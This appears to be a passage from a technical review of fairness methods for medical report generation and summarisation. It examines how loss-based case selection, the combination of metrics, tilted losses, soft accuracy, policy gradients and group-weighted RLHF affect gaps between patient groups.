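The selection rule adds cross-entropy and ranking loss without weights, so their relative influence depends on their units. Suppose one case has odd wording but the right findings, with a cross-entropy of 2.0 and a ranking loss of 0.1. Another misses a finding, with values of 1.2 and 0.7. The oddly worded case ranks higher, at 2.1 to 1.9, so if only one can be selected, the program discards the case with the clinical error. Tripling the ranking loss changes the sums to 2.3 and 3.3, and the case with the missed finding then ranks higher. Any weight above 1.33 on the ranking loss would reverse the order here, but a different pair of cases would need a different weight.

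The more a term varies from case to case, the more it influences selection. If cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ranking loss has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with cross-entropy and only 0.20 with the ranking loss. The combined rule would select almost the same cases as cross-entropy alone. The number of candidates also implicitly weights the ranking loss, because that loss is a sum over pairs. If a model gives every candidate the same score and the margin is 0.1, four candidates produce a loss of 0.3 and sixteen produce 1.5. The main text of the preprint specifies neither the margin nor the number of candidates.

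An equal weight was far from the best choice in the BRIO experiments, where the two terms formed a training loss. A weight of 1 on the ranking term raised ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 46.01, about half the gain from the best weight, 100. A weight of 1,000 was worse than 100. These values do not transfer to X-ray reports or to selection, but they show that the two terms can have very different scales.

A weighted sum is only one way to combine two criteria. A worst-of-two rule puts both measures on a common scale and judges each case by the worse one. A minimum-standard rule first selects every case that fails a clinical threshold, then fills the remaining places by cross-entropy. The table applies these rules to four invented cases, of which each rule keeps two. For the worst-of-two rule, the table gives each loss in standard deviations from its mean, assuming a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation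 of 0.4 for cross-entropy, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for the ranking loss.

| Rule | Odd wording (2.0, 0.1) | Missed finding (1.2, 0.7) | Mediocre on both (1.6, 0.4) | Good on both (1.0, 0.1) | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | Odd wording, mediocre |
| Ranking loss tripled | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | Missed finding, mediocre |
| Worst of two | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | Missed finding, odd wording |
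| Minimum standard (ranking loss of 0.5 or less) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Missed finding, odd wording |

Of these rules, only the plain sum fails to select the missed finding. Giving the clinical measure a larger weight fixes this, but a sufficiently strange text can still outrank a clinical error. Under the worst-of-two rule, good wording can never make up for poor clinical ranking. However, faulty references affect this rule more, because an extreme value on either measure is enough for selection.

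A minimum standard fits medicine best in principle, since it gives clinical failures priority however unusual the wording of other cases is. But the threshold is difficult to set, because if most cases fail, the program still has to choose among them, and if none fail, it goes back to selecting by cross-entropy. The ranking loss is also a poor basis for a minimum standard, because it measures only whether the model puts candidates in the right order. A true standard would need the model to write a report during training and the labeller to check it for missed findings, which takes much more computing time.

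Reinforcement learning offers some evidence that combining measures helps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained an X-ray model called UniRG-CXR to maximise a weighted sum of scores. The weights were 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for agreement on 14 findings, and 0.377 for RadGraph-F1, all taken from RadCliQ, an existing composite metric. In a second stage, they used another language model to count clinical errors and added a reward of $1/(1 + \text{errors})$ with a weight of 0.5.

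The model trained on the combination of metrics made more balanced gains than those trained on a single metric. The number of clinical errors fell steadily with the error-counting reward, but fluctuated without it and showed no consistent improvement. A clinical term in the reward can therefore change what a model learns, at least when it has an explicit weight and measures errors directly. However, the form of the reward matters for badly served patients, because removing the only error from a report raises the reward by 0.5, while going from four errors to three raises it by 0.05. Unless the algorithm rescales rewards for each patient, the incentive is mostly to perfect reports that are already nearly right.

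The final UniRG model had similar RadCliQ scores across sex, age and racial groups on the CheXpert Plus dataset. However, the dataset's official test set contains only 200 examinations, too few to rule out a moderate gap between groups. The experiment also did not isolate the combined reward's effect on such gaps, so it supports combining measures only as a way to improve average quality.

### Results on X-ray reports and medical papers

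Chen and colleagues tested their method on the models and tasks from their baseline audit: R2Gen and BART-large for X-ray reports, and BART-base and Llama 2 13B for papers from the medical literature database PubMed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original parameters and training only small additional matrices.

The main result is that the Metric-aware Fairness Difference (MFD) fell by an average of 35.27 per cent on the two X-ray tasks. However, the published formula for MFD may capture ordinary variation between patients instead of the gap between groups. The relative change in accuracy was typically within 2 per cent, and most comparisons showed no significant drop. Both figures come from the preprint. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' journal version in *Nature Computational Science* states the same conclusion without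 numbers.

An average percentage reduction can also misrepresent how much the gaps shrank. Suppose one gap shrinks from 4.0 to 3.6 points and another from 0.5 to 0.2. The reductions are 10 and 60 per cent, which average 35 per cent, but the average gap has fallen by only 16 per cent. The main text does not make clear which calculation produced the 35.27 per cent figure. But Chen and colleagues report that the method was particularly effective where the original gap was large, as between men and women, which suggests that tiny gaps do not account for the whole result.

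The change in accuracy should be converted into points in the same way. For a model with a ROUGE score of 40, a relative loss of 2 per cent is 0.8 points. Cutting a 2-point gap by 35 per cent narrows it by 0.7 points. A drop that looks negligible beside the overall score could therefore be as large as the improvement in fairness. In report generation, however, ROUGE and CheXpert precision and F1 rose for men, older patients and White patients. These groups had been behind on ROUGE, so their ROUGE gains fit the purpose of the method. On CheXpert, older and White patients had usually been ahead, so their gains narrow the gap only if younger and Black patients gained more.

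Most of the significant differences that the baseline audit found for intersectional groups were no longer significant with the new method. In report generation, the method also improved on the original model in all three CheXpert scores. These results are encouraging, but a difference that is no longer significant may still exist. If the researchers highlighted these groups because of the original model's results, part of each gap may have been due to chance, and the gap would tend to shrink in any retrained model. Averaging over five or more runs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because every run uses the same test patients.

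The results on PubMed show that the method also works outside radiology, and the gaps narrowed for both Llama 2 and BART. They provide little evidence about combining wording with clinical correctness, because CheXpert's checklist of chest findings does not apply to most medical papers, so the researchers presumably sorted those candidates by ROUGE alone. Llama 2 was used only for this task, so these experiments do not show that the clinical half of the rule helps a model of that size. The PubMed comparison in which the gap narrowed also included papers about humans and papers about animals. That is a difference between kinds of text, and a rule that selects hard cases without using labels could be expected to reduce it in the same way.

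Chen and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes one component at a time, and report that both the cross-entropy criterion and the ranking criterion helped reduce bias. They leave the figures to the supplement. The result supports using both criteria, but it doesn't show that adding them with equal weights is the best combination, or that selection itself is responsible for the gain. Testing whether selection is responsible would require comparisons with a model trained on the ranking loss for every case, as in BRIO, and with the control that keeps cases at random.

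The main text compares the method with unmodified versions of the same models and describes one other remedy, adding male cases. It doesn't mention group DRO and reports no comparison with balanced sampling by race or with the other hard-case methods. The improvement over average-loss training is therefore much better supported than any advantage over existing fairness methods.

Balanced sampling would have been an especially useful comparison. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested group DRO, the method of Lahoti and colleagues, and Just Train Twice on images from the same hospital. None of them did significantly better than balanced sampling for the worst group on any measure, and the two methods that work without group labels tended to do worse. Those models detected disease rather than writing reports, and they lacked a clinical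 ranking term, so the combined rule might still beat balanced sampling, but we can't know without the comparison.

### Agreement with radiologists

The method uses ROUGE and CheXpert both to sort the candidates and to evaluate the finished reports. Training towards a score tends to improve that score, even where the score departs from good medicine, so gains on these two are weaker evidence than gains on a metric not used in training. Bhosale and colleagues report gaps by race, age and sex separately for BLEU (another measure of word overlap), RadGraph-F1 and GREEN. Overlap between training and test metrics remains common in the field. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), for instance, uses one form of the RadGraph score as a training reward and another as a test measure, alongside GREEN.

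These metrics are useful only if they agree with radiologists. The *ReFINE* study measured this agreement on two datasets using Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the metric and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. ReXVal contains 200 pairs of generated and reference reports, in which six radiologists counted errors. Rad-100 contains 100 reports written by R2Gen, which three radiologists graded on seven criteria, including completeness and grammar.

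| Metric | What it compares | ReXVal | Rad-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Sequences of words | 0.491 | 0.16 |
| SembScore | Lists of 14 findings | 0.494 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Findings, body parts and relations | 0.516 | 0.09 |
| RadCliQ | A weighted mix of four metrics | 0.631 | 0.08 |
| GREEN | Errors that a language model identifies | 0.640 | Not tested |
| ReFINE | Predicted grades on several criteria | 0.751 | 0.23 |

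SembScore is the metric most similar to the CheXpert score, because it compares the same 14 entries using a newer labeller, CheXbert. On ReXVal, it agreed with radiologists no better than ROUGE-L did. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.49 means the metric puts about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, compared with 88 per cent for ReFINE. So the clinical half of the selection rule is not obviously closer to clinical judgement than the word-level half.

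There is a stronger case for combining word-level accuracy with clinical correctness than for using either alone. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph-F1, and on ReXVal it did clearly better than any of its components. Combining measures that make different errors can partly offset those errors. Some of RadCliQ's advantage may be an artefact, because its designers fitted the weights to radiologists' ratings of this kind, and the advantage disappeared on Rad-100.

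No existing metric exceeded a tau of 0.16 on Rad-100, which is a reason for caution in relying on R2Gen's scores. With 100 reports, a tau near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between the older metrics could easily be due to chance. Those metrics also aren't designed to measure some of the criteria, such as grammar. Even ReFINE, which its own designers tested here, reached only 0.23.

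Radiologists' grades are not a fixed standard either. According to *RadSEM* (2026), which proposes a finding-by-finding metric, human error counts depend on how graders divide a report into units and add up the results. If a report wrongly describes fluid on both sides of the chest, one grader might count one error and another might count two.

The style of the reference report also affects the scores. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite reference reports in other styles while preserving their clinical meaning. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found no change in clinical impact in 98.8 per cent of them. The researchers then scored the same reports from nine report-writing models against both versions. When they condensed the normal findings in MIMIC-CXR references, the model CheXOne rose from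 third place to first on RadCliQ, and the previous leader, Libra, fell to second.

Such sensitivity could create a gap between groups. If radiologists list every normal structure for some patients and write "no acute abnormality" for others, a model with one fixed style will match one kind of reference better than the other. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, so this remains a possibility. *RadAgent* (2026) describes a similar problem with GREEN on CT reports. GREEN treated normal and abnormal findings equally, so its score could fall sharply when the reference listed many normal findings and the generated report concentrated on disease. A group with more normal findings in its references would be at a disadvantage under that score, even if the model missed no disease.

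There is little direct evidence on whether a clinical metric's accuracy differs by group, but Zhang and colleagues provide some for the CheXpert labeller. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeller had marked "No Finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label was right for only 64.1 per cent of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or their combinations, but it did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. The researchers suggest that older patients' multiple illnesses may make their reports harder for both people and the program to label.

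This makes the CheXpert gap between age groups less trustworthy than the gaps by sex or race. The direction of the distortion is uncertain because the labeller is applied to both the generated report and the reference. If it misses the same disease in both, they count as agreeing. If it misses the disease only in the reference, a correct mention in the generated report counts as a false finding. When CheXpert is also used to rank the candidates, the second error would place a correct report below one that omits the disease. Training would then teach the model to omit the disease, most often for the oldest patients.

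## What it takes for the objective to be differentiable

Gradient descent can improve a model only if small changes in its parameters change the loss by small amounts. ROUGE and CheXpert scores don't behave like this. Suppose an X-ray model has to continue "the heart is" and gives "normal" a probability of 0.50 and "enlarged", the right word, 0.40. A training step that moves these to 0.47 and 0.43 lowers the cross-entropy on that word from 0.92 to 0.84, but the model still writes "normal" and its CheXpert score stays the same. When "enlarged" overtakes "normal", the score jumps. A graph of the score looks like a staircase, with a gradient of zero on every step and no gradient at the edges. The same is true of any fairness rule that counts decisions or compares proportions, as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) explain in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*.

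### Word choice, scoring and selection

A group-selective method can lose its gradient in three places. The first is text generation, where the model chooses whole words, so a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the text unchanged. Sampling the words at random doesn't help, because no gradient passes through the random draw. The second is scoring, because ROUGE counts matching words and the CheXpert labeller applies fixed rules. The third is selection, because a case is either in the selected set or out of it.

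Average-loss training avoids all three. It uses every case, and it measures the probability of a fixed reference text, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training. Liu and colleagues describe a drawback in *BRIO*. In training, the model always continues from the reference's correct words, but in use it continues from its own. After one wrong word, it may be continuing from a context that didn't occur in training, and its later words can get much worse.

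ROUGE and CheXpert scores are not differentiable, so methods that aim to improve them must optimise a differentiable surrogate instead. Selection is easier to handle, as long as the program selects cases by the same loss it trains on.

### Training on the highest losses

The sum of the $k$ highest losses is the largest sum that any set of $k$ cases can have:

$$F(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_{[i]}(\theta) = \max_{|S| = k} \; \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta)$$

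With losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 and $k = 2$, the three possible pairs have sums of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, so $F$, the largest, is 3.5. If the third loss rises to 1.5, it ties with the second. Swapping one for the other leaves the sum at 3.5, so $F$ doesn't jump, but it can have a kink at the tie, where its slope changes suddenly.

Away from ties, a small change in the parameters leaves the selected set as it is. The gradient of $F$ is then exactly the sum of the selected cases' gradients, and the program can treat the selection as fixed. At a tie there are several possible gradients, and each is a valid subgradient. For a convex function, a subgradient at $\theta$ is a vector $v$ such that $F(\theta') \ge F(\theta) + v \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$ for every other $\theta'$. The proof is short:

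1. Let $S$ be one of the tied sets and $v$ the gradient of its sum. At $\theta$, that sum equals $F(\theta)$.
2. If each loss is convex, the sum over $S$ at $\theta'$ is at least $F(\theta) + v \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$.
3. $F(\theta')$ is the maximum over all sets, so it is at least as large as the sum over $S$.

Neural network losses are not convex, so the inequality holds only approximately and only near $\theta$. The gradient is still exact wherever there is no tie.

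The worst group's loss is also a maximum, taken over groups instead of sets of cases, so the same reasoning applies. But a valid subgradient can still give a bad step. Suppose groups A and B both have a loss of 1.3, and the program follows only A's gradient. If the step lowers A's loss to 1.2 but raises B's to 1.6, the worst-group loss rises by 0.3. A weighted average of the two gradients is also a valid subgradient, and the right average would lower both losses if any direction can. This is one reason the gradual weights of group DRO are steadier than a rule that always trains on the single worst group. Smaller steps also help, and the algorithm of Fan and colleagues shrinks its steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far.

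Fan and colleagues distinguish the sum of the $k$ highest losses from the $k$-th highest loss alone. A hospital might prefer to minimise the second, such as the loss at the 90th percentile of patients. This quantity is also continuous, but it is generally not convex, even when each patient's loss is. With two patients, for instance, the second-highest loss is the minimum of the two, so training on it would ignore the patient who is worse off.

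### Selecting by one score and training on another

The argument fails if the program selects cases by one quantity and trains on another. Suppose it keeps one of two cases, X and Y, according to the sum of cross-entropy and ranking loss. A training step on X lowers its cross-entropy by 0.2 and changes nothing else:

| | X: cross-entropy + ranking loss | Y: cross-entropy + ranking loss | Case selected | Selected case's sum | Selected case's cross-entropy |
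|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1.6 + 0 = 1.6 | X | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| After the step | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 1.6 + 0 = 1.6 | Y | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the program trains on the sum, its loss falls from 1.7 to 1.6. If it selects by the sum but trains only on cross-entropy, its loss rises from 1.0 to 1.6, even though neither case got worse. When the sums tie at 1.6, the trained loss jumps by 0.7, from X's cross-entropy of 0.9 to Y's of 1.6. The gradient doesn't include this jump because it is computed only from the selected case's cross-entropy.

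Leaving out the jump can be useful, because an optimiser that accounted for it could keep the trained loss low by making X's ranking loss worse. X would then stay selected, and Y's higher cross-entropy would never count. Ordinary gradient steps don't push the model towards this, but they also no longer minimise any single objective. The theory for top-$k$ losses therefore doesn't apply, and the training loss is a poor guide to progress.

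A more practical problem is that a case can stay selected without improving. If unusual wording keeps X's cross-entropy from falling below 0.95, its sum stays at 1.65 and X keeps the only place. Y then gets no training, and X's high ranking loss, which is why the program selected it, falls only if training on cross-entropy happens to lower it. Training on the sum would target the ranking loss directly and could free the place for Y.

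### The claim that the medical method is "fully differentiable"

Chen and colleagues call the entire process "fully differentiable" in their preprint, but not in the abstract of the journal version. Read literally, the claim is too strong, because ROUGE, the CheXpert labeller and the choice of cases are not differentiable. For the most part, though, useful gradients still reach the model, which is what matters.

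The model scores each candidate report, and gradients pass through these scores, which depend smoothly on the model's parameters. Base models generate the candidates in advance, and ROUGE and CheXpert only sort them, so the order is constant during training and the method does not differentiate through text generation or the metrics. When a neighbouring pair in this order violates the margin, a step on the ranking loss raises the better candidate's score and lowers the worse one's.

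Since the sorting happens outside the gradient, any method of ranking texts would work, including a radiologist's judgement. For news summaries, *SCURank* (2026) keeps BRIO's training method but ranks candidates by how many important facts they contain instead of by ROUGE. It criticises an earlier alternative to ROUGE, ranking by a GPT model, as unstable and inconsistent.

A drawback of this approach is that training uses much less information than the metrics provide. If the margin depends only on rank, a candidate that scores 0.80 on CheXpert has to beat the next one by the same amount whether the next one scores 0.79 or 0.10. The stored candidates can also become outdated. If the model develops a new kind of error during training that none of them contains, the ranking loss cannot penalise it.

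Whether the selection step is sound depends on which loss the program trains on. If it trains on the same sum that it uses for selection, the objective for a batch $B$ is

$$F_B(\theta) = \max_{S \subset B,\; |S| = \gamma} \; \sum_{i \in S} \left( L_{\text{CE}}(i) + L_{\text{rank}}(i) \right)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}(i)$ and $L_{\text{rank}}(i)$ are the cross-entropy and ranking loss of case $i$, and $\gamma$ is the number of cases kept. This is a top-$k$ sum, so the gradient of the selected cases is valid. If the program trains only on cross-entropy, the objective has the jumps of the two-case example.

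The preprint's formulas define only the selected set, although its text implies that training also lowers the ranking loss. It describes both criteria as ways of "selecting cases for backpropagation" (computing the gradients), and its ablation study treats each criterion it removes as a form of selection. Checking the published GenFair code would settle whether training also lowers the ranking loss.

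Training on the ranking loss alone would give a valid gradient but spoil the model. Liu and colleagues found that after such training BRIO could no longer write summaries, though it could still choose well among another model's summaries. The ranking loss depends only on differences between whole candidates, so the model can satisfy it without keeping sensible probabilities for each word, and cross-entropy is needed to maintain them.

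### Soft weights by exponential tilting

A smoother alternative to selection is to train on every case but give more weight to those with higher losses. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, do this with the objective

$$\tilde{R}(t; \theta) = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t \ell_i(\theta)} \right)$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $t$ is the tilt. Its gradient is a weighted average of the cases' gradients, in which case $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. As $t$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the highest loss. In the example of cases X and Y, a tilt of 5 would give X 62 per cent of the weight before the step and 38 per cent after it. Hard selection would move its weight from 100 per cent to zero.

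The same formula works for groups if each group's mean loss replaces the individual losses and each group counts in proportion to its size. In the running example of 80 cases with a loss of 1.0 and 20 with a loss of 1.6, this gives:

| Tilt $t$ | Objective | Group B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average loss) | 1.12 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.44 | 99% |

Group DRO would also produce these weights in its first step if it started from the groups' shares of the data and used a step size of $t$. After that the methods differ, because group DRO accumulates losses over many steps, while tilting uses only the current ones.

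Li and colleagues also combine two tilts, one between groups and one within them:

$$\tilde{J}(t, \tau; \theta) = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{g} n_g \, e^{t \tilde{R}_g(\tau; \theta)} \right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$, and $\tilde{R}_g(\tau; \theta)$ is the tilted loss within it. A negative $\tau$ reduces the influence of unusually high losses inside a group, while a positive $t$ still gives more weight to groups that do badly. This could help in the earlier example, where group A had 14 faulty reference reports with a loss of 3.0, its other 66 cases had a loss of 0.58, and every case in group B had a loss of 1.6. With $\tau = -2$, the faulty reports would carry about 0.2 per cent of the weight within group A, compared with 17.5 per cent in an ordinary average. With $t = 1$, group B's weight would rise from 31 to 39 per cent. However, the formula cannot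 distinguish a faulty reference from a patient with a rare disease, so it would reduce the influence of both.

For a class of simple models, Li and colleagues prove that raising $t$ never increases the highest loss of the best solution and never lowers its average loss. Choosing $t$ therefore means trading average loss against highest loss, and the right value isn't obvious in advance. For positive tilts, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 200 on held-out data.

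Large tilts are also harder to train with. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, a longer version of the work, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) prove that the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to $t$ when $t$ is large. The objective then bends sharply where the worst-case loss has a kink, so training needs smaller steps. In their experiments, training took up to two or three times as long as average-loss training. Tilting removes the discontinuity in selection, but it still needs a differentiable loss for each case, so it does not make CheXpert trainable.

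### Soft accuracy

For yes-or-no questions there is a simple surrogate for accuracy. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, trained a model to decide from a photograph of the eye whether a patient had glaucoma. True accuracy gives each answer a score of one or zero. Soft accuracy replaces that score with the probability of the right answer:

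$$\text{Acc}^{\text{soft}}_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The training loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the gap between the highest and lowest group soft accuracies. Minimising this penalty raises the probability of correct answers in the worst group and lowers it in the best group. Groups in between get no gradient from the penalty. Half of the penalty's effect is therefore to worsen results for the best-served patients, although the cross-entropy term opposes this.

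Soft accuracy also has almost no gradient for the patients whom the model gets most badly wrong, so although it is smooth, it is nearly as flat there as the measure it replaces. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, the gradient of soft accuracy with respect to that answer's raw score is $p(1 - p)$, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy has a magnitude of $1 - p$. When $p$ is 0.01, these are about 0.01 and 0.99.

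Small batches could also cause problems. Gu and colleagues trained on two patients at a time and combined the gradients from four such batches. In their data, 90.3 per cent of patients were non-Hispanic, 4.3 per cent Hispanic and 5.4 per cent of unknown ethnicity. If the program calculates the gap separately for each batch of two, about 82 per cent of batches contain only one of these groups and so have no gap to reduce.

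The formula does not carry over easily to reports. A model that gives every word of a 60-word reference a probability of 0.9 is doing very well, but it gives the whole report a probability of only 0.002. A better surrogate would be the total probability of all reports that state the right findings, but there are too many such reports to add up their probabilities. A developer could approximate this total by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each finding, but good answers would not guarantee that its written reports mentioned the same findings.

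### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning can train on CheXpert scores without differentiating them. The model writes a text $y$ for an input $x$, a program gives it a reward $R(y)$, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. Although each text's reward is fixed, the expected reward changes smoothly with the model's probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

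The two sides are equal because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \ln p$. The right side is an average over texts the model might write, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few texts and averaging $(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The baseline $b$, often an average reward, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text. This is the policy-gradient estimator, and *FairGRPO* uses a related estimator for clinical diagnosis.

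The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a model mentions a patient's enlarged heart in 20 per cent of the reports it samples, and the reward is one if it does and zero otherwise. The true gradient with respect to the model's raw score for mentioning it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but estimates from single reports have a standard deviation of 0.32. The program would need 400 reports on this one patient to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 from the reward would reduce that to 225. Training spreads the sampling over many patients and steps, but it still has to write and score every report.

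Learning is even harder when successes are rare. If the model mentions the finding in only one of every thousand reports, nearly every sample receives no reward and provides little training signal. This method could therefore give the weakest signal for the patients whom the model serves worst. The ranking loss can do better here because one of its stored candidates may mention the finding even if the model almost never would.

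Liu and colleagues argue that their ranking method, BRIO, is more stable than reinforcement learning and less sensitive to the design of the reward. They compared it with GOLD on news articles, where BRIO had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.78 and GOLD scored at most 45.40. But GOLD learns from the reference summaries instead of sampling its own texts, so the result is weak evidence about policy gradients in general.

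### Penalties set by the true measure

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan combine a surrogate with the true measure. Their method starts from a limit that the developer wants to enforce, such as a maximum gap between groups. The model trains on the surrogate, while the true measure determines how heavily the surrogate counts. Let $L$ be the ordinary loss, $v_j$ the amount by which the model breaks limit $j$, and $s_j$ a differentiable surrogate for $v_j$. With $m$ limits, the method uses two functions:

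$$L_{\text{model}} = w_0 L(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j s_j(\theta) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{weights}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j(\theta)$$

The weights $w_0, \dots, w_m$ are non-negative and add up to one. Each round changes the model's parameters to lower $L_{\text{model}}$ and the weights to raise $L_{\text{weights}}$, so the procedure resembles a game between two players. Only the parameter update needs a gradient through the model, because the derivative of $L_{\text{weights}}$ with respect to $w_j$ is $v_j$, which the program can get by counting. If the model actually breaks a limit, that limit's weight rises, whatever the value of the surrogate.

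The experiment used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For each group, the researchers divided the share of high earners that the model recognised by the same share for everyone, and required a ratio of at least 95 per cent. The test results for women and Black people were:

| Training method | Ratio for women | Ratio for Black people | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
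| No limits | 89.5% | 81.6% | 14.2% |
| Surrogate for both model and weights | 106% | 111% | 15.5% |
| Surrogate for model, true measure for weights | 94.4% | 94.9% | 14.2% |

With the surrogate in both roles, the model overshot the target and made more errors. A surrogate can also fall short of the target, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) note in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. Using the true measure for the weights brought both ratios to 95.0 per cent on the training data and slightly below that on the test data, with no increase in the error rate. Even a limit on the true measure may therefore not hold exactly for new people.

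The formal guarantee applies to a random mixture of up to $m + 1$ models, and the census experiment needed three. In a hospital, the same X-ray might get a different report depending on which model the program drew. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues also offer a single-model version, but it has no guarantee. The proof also requires the surrogate to be at least as large as the true violation. The ranking loss doesn't meet this condition for missed findings, because it can be zero even when the model's own report omits a finding.

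Still, the basic idea could work for medical reports without the full theory. Every few hundred steps, a program could have the model write reports for some held-out patients, run the CheXpert labeller on those reports, and give more weight to the lowest-scoring groups. The weights would then depend on the findings the model reports. Writing the reports would take time, and each group would need enough patients for a reliable score.

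### A smaller surrogate gap with the same true gap

A surrogate can improve without any change in the true measure if the probabilities move but no answer crosses the decision threshold. In the following invented example, a model answers a yes-or-no question for ten patients in each group, and an answer is right when its probability exceeds 0.5:

| Group | Probabilities of the right answer | Soft accuracy | True accuracy |
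|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight at 0.90, two at 0.10 | 0.74 | 80% |
| B before training | Six at 0.70, four at 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% |
| B after training | Six at 0.95, four at 0.40 | 0.73 | 60% |
| B after different training | Five at 0.95, one at 0.45, four at 0.40 | 0.68 | 50% |

In the third row, the soft gap has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.01, but the model still gets the same four patients in group B wrong and the true gap is still 20 points. In the last row, the soft gap has shrunk to 0.06 while the true gap has grown to 30 points. Conversely, if the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.49 to 0.51 for four patients, soft accuracy would rise by less than 0.01 and true accuracy by 40 points.

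In one run by Gu and colleagues, the true gap was wider with the soft penalty than without it (6.04 points against 3.80), although the difference probably amounts to only two patients' answers. They do not report the soft gap after training, so it is unclear whether the surrogate or chance caused the wider gap.

Report models can fail in the same way. A group's cross-entropy might fall from 1.6 to 1.3 because the model got better at predicting stock phrases such as "no acute abnormality", while it misses just as many enlarged hearts as before. The ranking loss is closer to the clinical goal, but a model can learn to rank the stored candidates correctly and still write reports that omit the finding.

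A valid gradient therefore means only that a small enough step will usually lower the training loss on the cases in the batch. Whether the gap between patients narrows depends on how closely that loss tracks the quality of the finished reports, which cases are weighted most, and how well the improvement carries over to new patients. Average-loss training also has a valid gradient, and it produced the baseline models whose gaps Chen and colleagues set out to reduce.

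## Group weighting in preference training and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its finished text, so it depends less on how well cross-entropy tracks clinical quality. But it normally maximises the average reward, which can hide poor results for a group just as an average loss can. Since 2024, researchers have applied the worst-group idea to rewards and to the human preferences from which developers often derive them.

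Whether extra weight helps a group depends on why the groups differ. A report on any patient with an enlarged heart should mention it. If the model mentions it less often for older patients, the problem is unequal accuracy, and a single model could in principle serve both groups well. But if younger users want a short answer to a question and older users want a long one, no single answer will suit both. Unless the model receives the user's group as an input, giving one group more weight then makes the answers worse for the other, and developers have to decide how to compromise.

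### How a single reward overrules a minority

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a number $r(y)$ and predicts people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Finally, they train the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started.

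In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when one reward model has to represent everyone's preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose answer X over answer Y nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent choose X only one time in ten. Overall, people choose X 74 per cent of the time, so the reward model puts X ahead by $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. A separate reward model for the minority would put Y ahead by 2.20. Training on the shared reward teaches the language model to write X for everyone.

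In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70.4 per cent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The MaxMin method gives each group its own reward model. If the groups are unknown, it alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its assigned annotators' choices. Each step of language-model training then uses the reward model of the group with the lowest expected reward. In three pairs of simulated groups, the minority's win rate against the original model was 55.6 to 60.0 per cent with MaxMin and 45.0 to 46.0 per cent with a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one ratio of majority to minority data. The minority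 did better with MaxMin in all three pairs, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

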